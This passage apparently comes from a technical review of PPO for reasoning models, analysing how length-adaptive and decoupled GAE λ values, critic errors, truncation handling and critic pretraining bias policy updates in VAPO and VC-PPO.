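Setting the sum of the coefficients in proportion to length therefore fixes the average share that comes from the observed reward. For small α, that average is α.

| α | λ at 1,000 tokens | Weight at first token | Weight halfway | Average weight | Tokens with at least half the weight on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (VAPO) | 0.98 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 3.5% |
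| 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 100% |

Under VAPO's setting, an average of 95% of the estimate comes from the critic, and only the last 3.5% of the tokens take at least half of it from the reward. The reward's weight in the first token's estimate is millions of times smaller than the 0.006 that Yue and colleagues regard as effectively zero. For a 53-token summary, λ = 0.95 corresponds to an α of about 0.38, close to the second row of the table. Measured by the reward's share, VAPO therefore bootstraps more heavily than the early summarization runs did.

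The rule changes how far ahead the policy update takes the critic's predictions. Their weighted average distance is about 1/(1 − λ) tokens. At λ = 0.95 this is 20 tokens, or about a sentence. In VAPO it is 5% of the response, which is 500 tokens in a response of 10,000. The critic's prediction may not reflect whether a step was useful after one more sentence, but it may do so several paragraphs later, once the model has followed up on the step. Averaging over hundreds of prefixes also reduces errors that vary between predictions, but not an error they all share.

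The argument about short responses is less convincing. A reward of zero or one has a variance of at most 0.25, whatever the response length. Wei and colleagues derive an upper limit on the variance of an update that multiplies such a reward by the summed gradients of all tokens, and this limit grows in proportion to length. Neither result suggests that short responses need the most variance reduction, yet the rule bootstraps them over the fewest tokens. At α = 0.05, a response of 20 tokens gets λ = 0 and a shorter one gets a negative λ, so the code has to impose a minimum value, which Wei and colleagues set to zero in their control experiments.

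A λ that depends on response length can bias the advantage estimates even when the critic is perfect, which a fixed λ does not do. The length is known only when the response ends, so the weight on a TD error depends on tokens that come after it. Suppose two candidate tokens both lead to success half the time, and the critic predicts this correctly. Both have a true advantage of zero. After the first candidate, the next token settles the outcome, and successful responses end at 100 tokens while failures run to 1,000. With α = 0.05, λ is 0.8 for the successes and 0.98 for the failures. The first candidate's estimated advantage is then 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.40 after a success and 0.98 × (−0.5) = −0.49 after a failure, an average of −0.045. After the second candidate, all responses have the same length, so its estimates average to zero. The update therefore favors the second candidate, although the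 two are equally good. The effect is small here and vanishes at λ = 1.

Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, question whether the formula is optimal or just a well-tuned heuristic, and suggest that results may be sensitive to α. They offer no experiments, but their first point is supported by the derivation, which gives no reason for making the sum proportional to length rather than, for example, its square root. They also worry that the reward may fade too much in very long responses. This concern is partly met because the first token's weight approaches a limit of exp(−1/α), and barely changes with length beyond a few hundred tokens, though at α = 0.05 it is negligible at every length.

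### VAPO's test of the rule

Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems without supervised fine-tuning beforehand. A checker supplied the reward. They measured the model's average pass rate over 32 attempts on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition.

The plain PPO baseline used λ = 0.95 for both the policy and the critic, γ = 1, and a critic initialized from a reward model. Each batch had 8,192 prompts with one response each. This baseline scored only 5 points, and its responses shrank until the model answered without reasoning.

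VAPO makes seven changes to the baseline. It uses length-adaptive λ, trains the critic alone for 50 steps before the policy starts to learn, and trains the critic on the observed reward. It raises the upper clipping margin from 0.2 to 0.28, gives every token in a batch equal weight in the loss, and adds a term that trains the policy to imitate correct responses. It also draws 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, without changing the number of responses per batch. The full method scored 60.4 within 5,000 gradient steps, and three repeated runs peaked at 60 to 61.

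Without length-adaptive λ, VAPO scored 45. The 15-point difference is equivalent to four or five of the competition's 30 problems. Two methods without a critic were run on the same base model. DeepSeek's GRPO run scored 47, and DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, scored 50. VAPO outscores them only with length-adaptive λ.

The paper does not state which fixed λ replaced the rule. It was probably 0.95, which the baseline uses and which Yue and colleagues criticize when they introduce the rule. If so, the policy's λ no longer varies with length and is also much lower for long responses. A fixed λ of 0.998 would match the rule at 10,000 tokens and differ only on shorter responses, but the ablation does not include that run, or any run with λ_policy = 1 or a different α. The 15-point difference is therefore good evidence against 0.95 for long reasoning, but it does not show that λ has to adapt to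 each response, or that a policy that takes 95% of its estimate from the critic learns better than one that relies on the reward.

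## When the critic's predictions change the policy gradient

Whether a policy can safely take 95% of its estimate from the critic depends on the critic's errors. Let V*(s) be the true expected final reward from prefix s under the current policy, and let

e(s) = V(s) − V*(s)

be the critic's error there. A positive error means that the critic is too optimistic.

### Which errors remain in the gradient

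Substituting V = V* + e into the formula for A_t gives the advantage that a perfect critic would produce, plus

−e(s_t) + (1 − λ) Σ λ^(k−1) e(s_{t+k})

where k again runs from 1 to T − t.

The part of the advantage estimate that a perfect critic would give is correct on average at any fixed λ. Its first TD error is the true advantage of a_t, and its later TD errors are the true advantages of later tokens. At any prefix, true advantages average to zero over the policy's choices, an identity that *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses. The later TD errors therefore add only noise.

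The error at the current prefix, −e(s_t), is the same for every candidate token, so it drops out of the expected gradient like any other baseline. The sum remains, because every later prefix contains a_t. Token t therefore contributes a bias of

E[ (1 − λ) Σ λ^(k−1) e(s_{t+k}) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

This is guaranteed to be zero if λ = 1, because the factor 1 − λ vanishes, or if the critic is perfect, because every e is zero. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) explain in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that the second condition is strict, since the critic has to match the true value at every prefix the policy visits. Errors can also cancel by luck, if their weighted sum has the same average after every candidate token. The gradient changes only when the critic is more wrong after some tokens than after others. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against λ below one in language-model training because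 of this bias.

Schulman and colleagues also note that GAE acts as if the policy earned a small reward whenever the critic's prediction rose. When λ is one, every change counts in full, so an undeserved rise and the later fall that corrects it cancel. If λ is lower, the later fall counts for less, and the token that caused the rise keeps part of the credit.

### A choice between two tokens

Suppose the policy can choose token a or token b after some prefix, and n more tokens follow either one. Responses that continue from a succeed 80% of the time, but the critic predicts 0.4 throughout. Responses that continue from b succeed 50% of the time, and the critic predicts 0.6.

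The final reward has weight λ^n and the critic's predictions have the rest. On average, the estimate for a is 0.8λ^n + 0.4(1 − λ^n), and for b it is 0.5λ^n + 0.6(1 − λ^n). The expected difference between their advantages is

0.3 − 0.5(1 − λ^n)

The first term is the true difference, and the second is the bias. The update favors the worse token once λ^n falls below 0.4, which happens beyond about 18 tokens at λ = 0.95, 91 at 0.99 and 916 at 0.999.

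| λ | 10 tokens remaining | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.10 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | +0.25 | +0.10 | −0.02 | −0.20 |
| 0.999 | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.25 | −0.02 |
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

More generally, if the better token's true value is higher by g but the critic predicts that it is lower by h, the update favors the worse token when the reward's weight falls below h/(g + h). In a long response, even a small ranking error can cause this. With g = 0.3 and h = 0.01, the update reverses after 67 tokens at λ = 0.95. But if the critic ranks the two tokens correctly and their continuations are equally long, no λ reverses the update, however far the predictions are from the true values.

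The example assumes that the critic stays wrong until the end. If its predictions become accurate after m tokens, only the first m predictions contribute to the bias, and m replaces n in the formula. At λ = 0.95, the preference then reverses if the critic stays wrong for more than about 18 tokens. Under VAPO's length-adaptive rule, the limit is about 4.6% of the response, or 458 tokens in a response of 10,000. Many reasoning steps prove useful or useless within a few hundred tokens, but few within 18, which is a reason to use the rule that does not depend on variance.

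The critic's errors can average to zero even when the update favors the wrong token. If the policy chooses token a 20% of the time, the errors after the choice average 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. Before the choice, the true expected reward is 0.56, and the critic may predict exactly that. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the bias of a K-step estimate as the critic's error K steps later minus its current error, averaged over trajectories. In this example, that average is zero. The derivation also multiplies the later error by γ^K, so a larger K reduces the bias when γ < 1. With γ = 1, a larger K helps only if the critic is more accurate at the later step.

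Collecting more responses does not remove the bias either. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely a batch's gradient points in the true direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of responses, ν measures the noise, and c is the cosine with the true gradient that remains after averaging over unlimited data. Bootstrapping can lower both ν and c. For example, suppose a bootstrapped estimator has c = 0.6 and ν = 1,000, while an unbiased one has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. The bootstrapped estimator points closer to the true gradient for batches of up to about 690 responses, after which the unbiased one is better.

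Wei and colleagues tested this approximation on two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. In the harder task, a running robot, all the bootstrapped PPO estimates had a lower c than GRPO's, and c fell the most during training for the most heavily bootstrapped one. PPO had less noise than GRPO in 66 of 90 comparisons. The researchers did not measure c for language models, where a reference gradient would take far more computation.

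### A constant error can change response length

A critic that is wrong by the same amount everywhere still ranks all prefixes correctly. But with λ below one, this error is harmless only if all continuations have the same length.

Suppose the critic's prediction is too high by c at every prefix. The differences between neighboring predictions are still correct, so only the last TD error, R − V(s_T), is wrong, and it is too low by c. GAE multiplies this error by λ^n for a token with n tokens after it, so the token's advantage is too low by cλ^n. In the bias formula, the bootstrapped predictions add c(1 − λ^n), which grows with n when λ < 1, and the baseline subtracts c. A reward below the prediction therefore lowers an early token's advantage less in a longer response.

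At λ = 0.99, the same critic error affects two equally good tokens differently if one is followed by 50 more tokens and the other by 500. If the critic's predictions are too high by c = 0.1, the first token's advantage is too low by 0.061 and the second's by less than 0.001, so the update favors the longer response. If c = −0.1, the update favors the shorter response by the same amount. The difference is greatest between stopping and continuing because the end marker's advantage contains the whole error, so predictions that are too high discourage stopping and predictions that are too low encourage it.

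The effect fades far from the end of a response. At λ = 0.99, a constant error in the critic's predictions hardly affects the choice between continuations of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, because the resulting error in the advantage is almost zero for both. A length-adaptive λ also gives the first tokens of long and short responses nearly the same error, but the end marker's advantage still contains the full error.

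Yuan and colleagues found that response length collapsed when the critic started as a copy of the reward model, which scores early prefixes too low. They attribute this to the positive advantages that early tokens received. But a positive shift shared by all candidate tokens at a prefix averages out of the policy gradient. The bias formula suggests a more direct cause: stopping is credited with the observed reward, while continuing is credited with the critic's predictions, which are too low.

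The policy can also respond to errors in the critic's predictions that vary with response length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) goes as far as using a frozen critic's score as the reward. It reports that responses became 35% shorter during training without a correction for the critic's preference for short answers, and 34% longer with the full correction.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) derives a length effect with a different source, for PPO code that averages the loss over a response's T tokens. With λ below one, the final reward's total weight over all tokens has a ceiling that does not depend on length, so dividing by T makes the average smaller for longer responses. The update therefore pushes short failures down more strongly than long ones, and short successes up more strongly than long ones. This favors longer responses when the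 answer is wrong and shorter ones when it is right. Dividing by a constant instead largely removes this effect, but the constant-error effect remains.

Their experiment does not separate the two effects. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four problems that it never solved, with a reward of −0.5 for each failure. The loss fell as responses grew longer. Their theorem assumes that the reward minus the critic's last prediction has the same sign as the reward. For these problems, that assumption means the critic predicted more than −0.5 and so was too optimistic. That optimism would also lengthen responses.

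Fatemi and colleagues also warn that at λ = 1 the critic's errors accumulate in proportion to length. Their bound adds up the largest possible TD error at every token, but the actual TD errors telescope, so their sum cannot exceed the range of the critic's predictions plus the final reward.

For agents that alternate between writing and using tools, Ren and colleagues apply λ once per turn instead of once per token. The critic's predictions inside a turn cancel, so only errors at the boundaries between turns can bias the turn's shared advantage. A constant error could then favor more or fewer turns, but its effect would no longer depend on the number of tokens in each turn.

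### Does an arbitrary value function add no bias?

Yuan and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), trains the critic at λ = 1 while the policy uses a lower value. To justify the combination, they argue in their Equation 8 that plugging in an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. The argument runs as follows:

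1. Let V̄ be any value function, however trained. Define the h-step return as the rewards over the next h tokens plus V̄(s_{t+h}), or as the observed rewards alone if the response ends first.
2. GAE is a weighted average of these returns, minus V̄(s_t).
3. V̄(s_t) does not depend on the current token, so its contribution to the expected gradient is zero.
4. Only the weighted average of the returns remains, so V̄ has added no bias.

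The first three steps are correct. The fourth does not follow, because every return except the longest still contains V̄ at a later prefix. The algebra removes the baseline but not the bootstrapped predictions, so it proves that two expressions have the same expectation, but not that either equals the true policy gradient.

The two-token example is a counterexample. If the policy chooses each token half the time and the continuation is long, both sides of the equation give a gradient of about −0.05 with respect to the log-odds of token a, but the true gradient is +0.075. Schulman and colleagues state the condition the argument is missing. Apart from the baseline, the estimate must on average equal the expected reward after the current token. An arbitrary V̄ does not satisfy this condition when λ is below one.

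The claim is defensible if "additional" bias means bias beyond that of ordinary GAE with the same critic. The bias formula contains the policy's λ and the critic's errors, but not the λ that produced the critic's training targets, so the two λ values can differ without adding an error term. If training at λ = 1 makes the critic more accurate, separating the values reduces the bias. This reading also fits the rest of the paper, where Yuan and colleagues describe the policy's λ as a trade-off between bias and variance. That trade-off would not exist if an arbitrary value function never added bias.

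### Responses that reach the length limit

Even at λ = 1, the critic's predictions at later prefixes can affect the policy gradient if a response reaches the length limit before its end marker. A checker then usually finds no answer to score, so the training code has to substitute something for the reward.

In general reinforcement learning, the critic often fills this gap. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) modified PPO to use the critic's prediction at the last state when a time limit cuts an episode short. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for training environments, distinguishes termination, after which no reward can follow, from truncation, where the episode could have continued. Only truncation requires an estimate of the final state's value. Shen and colleagues give the same rule in their survey of language-model methods.

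If s_c is the prefix at the cutoff, the advantage at λ = 1 becomes

A_t = V(s_c) − V(s_t)

The baseline still cancels, but the cutoff state s_c contains a_t, so the critic's error there, e(s_c), enters the gradient at full weight. A constant error now matters even at λ = 1. If the critic is too optimistic by 0.1 everywhere, the advantages in completed responses are 0.1 too low, while in cut-off responses the baseline error and the bootstrap error cancel. The update therefore favors responses that reach the length limit.

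With λ below one, the prediction at the cutoff has weight λ^n, so it mainly affects the advantages of the tokens just before the cutoff. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) notes that near the cutoff, GAE puts all the leftover weight on the longest available estimate, and proposes spreading it over the shorter ones as well. *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023) discards the advantages closest to the cutoff, where the bias is larger. Neither proposal was designed for a single reward at the end of a text.

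Whether to bootstrap at a length limit depends on the limit's purpose. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, recommends bootstrapping when the cutoff only limits data collection, but not when the time limit is part of the task. If the same limit will apply when the language model is used, an unfinished answer is a failure, so a reward of zero is correct and λ = 1 remains unbiased. If the limit only saves computation during training, a reward of zero penalizes reasoning that might have succeeded. Bootstrapping fits that case better in principle, but the critic has never been trained on outcomes beyond the limit, so its prediction there extrapolates from responses that finished earlier.

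That difficulty is smaller if the unfinished responses are later completed and receive their rewards. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) extends GAE to partly generated responses so that the policy can learn before they finish.

The choice can reverse the sign of the update. The table shows the advantage at λ = 1 for a token where the critic predicts 0.5, in a response where it predicts 0.7 at the cutoff.

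| Treatment of the cut-off response | Value in place of the reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 0 | −0.5 |
| Penalize it | −1 | −1.5 |
| Exclude it from the policy update | none | 0 |
| Bootstrap from the critic | 0.7 | +0.2 |

Several recipes for long reasoning use one of the first three treatments. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes giving cut-off responses an accuracy reward of zero. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 40% of responses were cut off at the start of training. Responses shortened less when the advantages of cut-off responses were set to zero instead. *DAPO* (2025) penalizes cut-off responses by default, and also tests excluding them and using a milder penalty that depends on length.

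Excluding cut-off responses avoids the critic's error but also removes the pressure to finish. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which trained models to write code, excluding more of them made responses lengthen faster and level off closer to the length limit. Excluding all of them brought a rapid early gain and then a decline. The best final results came from excluding only the cut-off responses that met further conditions, such as not being repetitive.

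In code, termination and truncation can differ by a single value. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for computing advantages on GPUs, stops the GAE sum at the end of an episode in both cases. It uses zero as the next prediction after termination, and a value supplied by the caller after truncation. The caller has to supply that value because the next one in memory belongs to a different episode. Code that treats a cut-off response as finished and finds no reward for it therefore counts it as wrong, even if nobody intended that.

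## Using one λ for the policy and another for the critic

After each batch of responses, PPO uses the critic's predictions to compute an advantage for every token, which trains the policy, and a target for every prefix, which trains the critic. Both calculations can use the critic's later predictions in place of the observed reward. λ_policy and λ_critic set how much the advantages and the targets, respectively, rely on those predictions.

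Most code uses a single λ for both the policy and the critic. It adds V(s_t) to the advantage and uses the sum as the critic's target, which implicitly sets λ_critic equal to λ_policy, as Aitchison and Sweetser point out in *DNA* (2022). Their example is OpenAI's PPO2 code, which Ziegler and colleagues adopted for language models. GAE doesn't require the two values to be equal. In the robot experiments from the 2015 paper that gave GAE its name, the critic learned from observed returns regardless of the policy's λ, and bootstrapped targets made no noticeable difference.

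### The four combinations

| λ_policy | λ_critic | What the policy learns from | What the critic learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Observed reward, with the critic as baseline | Observed reward |
| Below 1 | Below 1 | Observed reward and later predictions | Observed reward and its own later predictions |
| Below 1 | 1 | Observed reward and later predictions | Observed reward |
| 1 | Below 1 | Observed reward, with the critic as baseline | Observed reward and its own later predictions |

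By default, verl and OpenRLHF set both λs to 1, and Hugging Face's trainer sets both to 0.95. When both are below 1, the critic's error at a late prefix directly affects the policy's update. The error also enters the critic's targets for earlier prefixes, and through them it can affect later updates.

Decoupled GAE usually means λ_policy below 1 and λ_critic at 1. Yuan and colleagues proposed this in VC-PPO for long mathematical reasoning, with λ_policy at 0.95. Developers now use it at a much larger scale. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) combine λ_critic = 1 with a length-adaptive λ_policy, and report that their method helped train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

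The reverse, λ_policy = 1 with λ_critic below 1, keeps the policy gradient unbiased because the critic is still only a baseline. But lowering λ_critic may make the baseline worse, and its only benefit is less noise in the critic's targets. That noise is already small when there is a single final reward.

Decoupling adds one step to PPO:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and a checker or reward model scores them.
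2. The critic makes a prediction at every prefix. The code stores these predictions and treats them as constants.
3. A backward pass through each response with λ_policy produces the policy's advantages.
4. Another backward pass with λ_critic produces a second set of advantages. Adding the stored predictions to these gives the critic's targets. At λ_critic = 1 without a KL penalty, the code can skip this pass and copy the final reward to every prefix.
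5. The policy takes clipped gradient steps using the first set of advantages, and the critic takes squared-error steps towards its targets.

The additional pass works on stored numbers, so it takes almost no compute compared with running the models. The four-token example shows its effect with λ_policy = 0.5.

| | Prefix 1 | Prefix 2 | Prefix 3 | Prefix 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
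| Policy's advantage, correct answer | +0.1 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Critic's target at λ_critic = 0.5, correct | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Critic's target at λ_critic = 0.5, incorrect | 0.475 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Critic's target at λ_critic = 1, correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Critic's target at λ_critic = 1, incorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome changes the first prefix's target by only 0.125 with a shared λ of 0.5, compared with 1 when λ_critic = 1. The policy's advantages in this batch are the same in both cases. Decoupling affects the policy only later, through the predictions of a critic trained on different targets.

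### The case for observed rewards as targets

Yuan and colleagues give two reasons for setting λ_critic to 1. One is that the final reward has weight λ^(T−t) in the critic's target, as it does in the policy's estimate, so with λ below 1 it counts for less at earlier tokens. *VAPO* repeats the argument and describes the resulting critic updates as almost entirely bootstrapped.

The other reason is stability. At λ_critic = 1, the critic's targets are fixed numbers, and each gradient step reduces an ordinary squared error. Below 1, the targets include the critic's own predictions. The code treats these predictions as constants during each step, which is called a semi-gradient update, then recomputes them for the next batch with the updated critic. Raising V(s_t) also tends to raise the prediction at the next prefix, because the two prefixes are almost the same text. That prediction is part of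 the new target for s_t, so an error can reinforce itself.

The usual objection to observed returns is their noise, but noise matters less when each response gets only one score, and it also seems to do less damage to the critic than to the policy. In three Atari games, Aitchison and Sweetser divided the size of the noise in a gradient by the size of the gradient itself. At the end of training, the ratio was about 220 for the policy and 17.5 for the critic. They concluded that the policy needs low-variance estimates and the critic needs low-bias ones. Using λ_policy = 0.8 with λ_critic = 0.95 worked better than using either value for both. Atari games give rewards throughout an episode, so the best λ values may not carry over to text, but the case for a higher λ_critic should be stronger when there is only one reward.

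### Does the reward really fade?

The weight λ^(T−t) on the reward applies to a single update. Once the critic has learned from the reward near the end of a response, its better predictions there become part of the targets for earlier prefixes, and the next round of updates carries the information further back. The critic can therefore still learn to predict the reward from early prefixes when the weight is small.

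A simplified case shows how long this takes. Suppose the policy is fixed, the critic starts with the same error at every prefix, and in each round it fits the average of its targets exactly. For a prefix n tokens shorter than the last one, a share 1 − λ^n of the error is left after one round. After j rounds, the share left is the probability of getting at least j heads in n flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − λ. Half of the error is gone after roughly n(1 − λ) rounds.

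| Distance from the end | λ_critic = 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 6 rounds | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 51 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 tokens | 501 | 101 | 11 | 1 |

A round here means a new batch of responses with newly computed targets. The best run in *VAPO* took 5,000 gradient steps, and its batches of 8,192 responses and mini-batches of 512 imply about 310 rounds. At λ_critic = 0.95, that would be enough for the reward to propagate to prefixes 1,000 tokens from the end, but not to those 10,000 tokens from the end.

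Real training should be slower than this. The critic moves only part of the way to its targets in each round, and the policy changes meanwhile, so information that reaches an early prefix may describe an older policy. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) gives a much more pessimistic result for general reinforcement learning: the number of temporal-difference updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay of the reward. The paper adds that observed returns have high variance, because they have to average over all possible futures.

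More rounds do not help if the critic cannot represent the true values. Suppose it cannot distinguish promising prefixes, from which 90% of responses succeed, from poor ones, from which 10% succeed, and predicts 0.5 for both. An earlier prefix always leads to the promising kind. If the critic stays uncertain for the remaining 50 tokens, the earlier prefix's average target at λ_critic = 0.95 is

0.077 × 0.9 + 0.923 × 0.5 ≈ 0.53

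and it stays there however long training lasts. With observed rewards, the average target is 0.9, which the critic can learn if it recognizes the earlier prefix. The argument for λ_critic = 1 is therefore about speed and approximation error, and both matter more as responses get longer.

### A direct comparison of critic targets

Qi and colleagues tested different critic targets with λ_policy fixed at 0.99. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, using 1,024 responses in each of 1,500 iterations. A sound training method should reach nearly 100% reward on such a small set, so failure points to a problem with the optimization. The critic's output was limited to the range of possible rewards, so extreme predictions can't explain a failure.

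With λ_critic = 0.99, training remained unstable. Raising λ_critic to 1 made the reward rise faster and more steadily, and also steadied accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not in the training set. Nothing else changed, so this is the cleanest evidence for decoupling. However, it comes from one small model and does not show whether the instability came from slow transmission of the reward or from feedback in the targets.

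The unstable run looked excellent on a standard measure of critic quality. Explained variance compares the critic's errors with the variation in its targets:

1 − Var(target − V) / Var(target)

An explained variance of one means that the critic predicts the targets perfectly, apart from any constant error. Zero means that it does no better than a constant prediction, and a negative value means that it does worse. In the run with λ_critic = 0.99, explained variance quickly approached one.

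It did so because the targets were mostly made of the critic's own predictions. Suppose a critic's predictions are constant within each response and vary between responses with a variance of 0.04, but are unrelated to which responses succeed. Half of the responses succeed, so the reward has a variance of 0.25. About 300 tokens from the end, a target at λ = 0.99 is 95% prediction and 5% reward. The critic's explained variance is 0.98 against these targets but −0.16 against the observed rewards, which means it predicts rewards worse than a constant would.

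Explained variance can therefore be interpreted only if its target is stated, and values for runs with different λ_critic are comparable only if both use the observed reward. Hou et al. and Venkatraman et al. measure it against the observed reward. At λ_policy = 1, R − V(s_t) is the policy's advantage, so an explained variance of 0.4 measured this way means that the critic removes 40% of the variance that the advantages would have with a constant baseline.

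Even this version of explained variance misses some errors. It stays the same if every prediction is lowered by 0.3, although a constant error can change response length when λ_policy is below 1. A critic can also score well by recognizing which prompts are easy, without telling good responses from bad ones. Even a perfect critic usually scores below one, because the rest of the response is still random.

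Training the critic on observed-reward targets also doesn't guarantee that it will detect individual mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained a standard critic this way, and its predictions of whether the chance of success would rise or fall between points in a response were about as accurate as random guessing.

### When the critic starts as a reward model

λ_critic determines what the critic learns from, but the policy starts using its predictions before it has learned much. This is how a critic copied from the reward model caused the length collapse that Yuan and colleagues observed. Responses became shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell with them.

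The low predictions on early prefixes arise because a reward model is trained to score a response only at its end marker. Yuan and colleagues found that its outputs were lower at earlier prefixes, presumably because the text looked less complete. Predictions that rise as the response proceeds make TD errors positive on average, and GAE adds them up. The checker that supplied the reward read only the final answer and didn't reward brevity, so Yuan and colleagues attribute the loss of length to the resulting advantages.

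The more direct cause, the comparison between stopping and continuing, can shorten responses even when continuing would earn more reward. Suppose that rewards are 1 and −1, as in VC-PPO. If the model answers now, it is right 30% of the time, for an average reward of −0.4. If it reasons for several hundred more tokens, it is right 50% of the time, for an average of 0. But the critic predicts −0.6 at every prefix in between. At λ_policy = 0.95, the estimate for continuing is close to −0.6 and the estimate for stopping is −0.4, so the update favors answering too early.

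Earlier work had noticed the mismatch but found it less harmful. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) calls the reward model a less-than-perfect starting point for the critic, but reports similar results whether the critic starts from the reward model or the supervised model. The mismatch does more harm in long reasoning, because the policy starts with a useful behavior that training can undo. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned their policy on a few dozen examples that showed reasoning before the answer, and they argue that the better the initial policy is, the more important it is for the critic to match it.

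At λ_policy = 1, the same critic's error would add noise but should not by itself favor short responses, because the advantages of stopping and continuing would each be their own observed reward minus the same prediction. This is an inference, since neither VC-PPO nor VAPO tested this combination.

The features of PPO code that break the proof that a baseline adds no bias could bring the problem back. The plain PPO run that *VAPO* uses for comparison averages the loss over each response's tokens, which favors short responses when the critic's predictions are too low. Clipping could add more bias if the critic predicts less than the lowest possible reward, because even failed responses would then have positive advantages. A run with an untrained critic, λ_policy = 1 and a loss divided by a constant instead of by response length would show how much of the collapse comes from bootstrapping.

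### Training the critic before the policy

VC-PPO trains the critic before starting PPO. A fixed policy generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their observed rewards, with λ = 1. Yuan and colleagues continue until the loss and explained variance are what they call sufficiently low, although higher explained variance is better. They then save the critic and start PPO from it, which kept response length from collapsing.

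The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the quick fall as the critic finding the right range of values, and the slow fall as the critic learning which tokens help. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on AIME was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting at 150 steps. But the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was no lower with 150 steps than with 100, so the evidence that 100 steps is best is weak.

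Starting the critic from the policy avoids the reward model's low scores on early prefixes, but the critic then starts without having learned anything about the reward. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, reproduced the method of Hou and colleagues with a four-billion-parameter model, but without the large-scale critic pretraining. When policy updates began, after ten steps of training the critic alone, its explained variance was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on problems that required a Python tool, which means the variance of its errors was about four and six times that of its targets. The critic did not predict as well as a constant until about step 30 on mathematics and step 36 on tool use.

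The method was less accurate than GRPO early in training. Averaged over three years of AIME, it trailed by 9.9 points on mathematics at step 100 and by 1.7 at step 500. With the Python tool, it trailed by 6 points at step 100 and led by 1.4 at step 500. Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the untrained critic. That fits the tool-use results, where training accuracy was lower from the beginning. On mathematics, however, the gap opened only after about step 50, when the critic's explained variance was already positive, so something else probably contributed.

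Papers differ widely on how much pretraining a critic needs. *VAPO* uses 50 steps, and Wei and colleagues use 250 updates of 64 responses each for their terminal agents. Hou and colleagues consider large-scale pretraining essential. On their small set of solvable problems, Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from training the critic first, but they still pretrained it for 15 iterations in their larger runs.

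Pretraining matches the critic only to the initial policy, which then keeps changing. Hou and colleagues therefore update the critic twice for each policy update. With only one, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.0% on AIME 2025 and from 74.8% to 69.8% on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems. The critic's predictions also explained clearly less of the variance in the observed reward after about 400 steps. These runs already used λ_critic = 1, so unbiased targets alone did not keep the critic up to date.

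### What the VC-PPO and VAPO ablations removed

Both ByteDance papers tested their changes to the critic by removing them one at a time, using Qwen2.5-32B and measuring average accuracy on AIME. The VC-PPO runs had a context limit of about 8,000 tokens and no KL penalty.

| Run | VC-PPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without critic pretraining | – | 11 |
| Full method without decoupled GAE | 29.4 | 33 |
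| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |

In VC-PPO, decoupling appears to add 12.5 points, lifting the method from below GRPO's score of 35.8 to above it. But it is unclear which λ values the row labeled "without decoupled GAE" used. The label suggests that both were 0.95, as in plain PPO, but the row has the same scores as the λ_policy = 1 run in the paper's separate comparison of policy settings on AIME (29.4%), AIME with 32 attempts per problem (66.7%), and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (46.9%). Only the programming scores differ, at 9.9 and 8.4.

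Three matches are unlikely if these were separate runs. If they were the same run, both λ values were 1 without "decoupling", so the critic learned from observed rewards either way. The 12.5-point difference would then measure the benefit of letting the policy bootstrap, not the effect of λ_critic. If both values were instead 0.95, the difference would measure the effect of the critic's targets. Yuan and colleagues do not give the setting, so the result is not clear support for λ_critic = 1.

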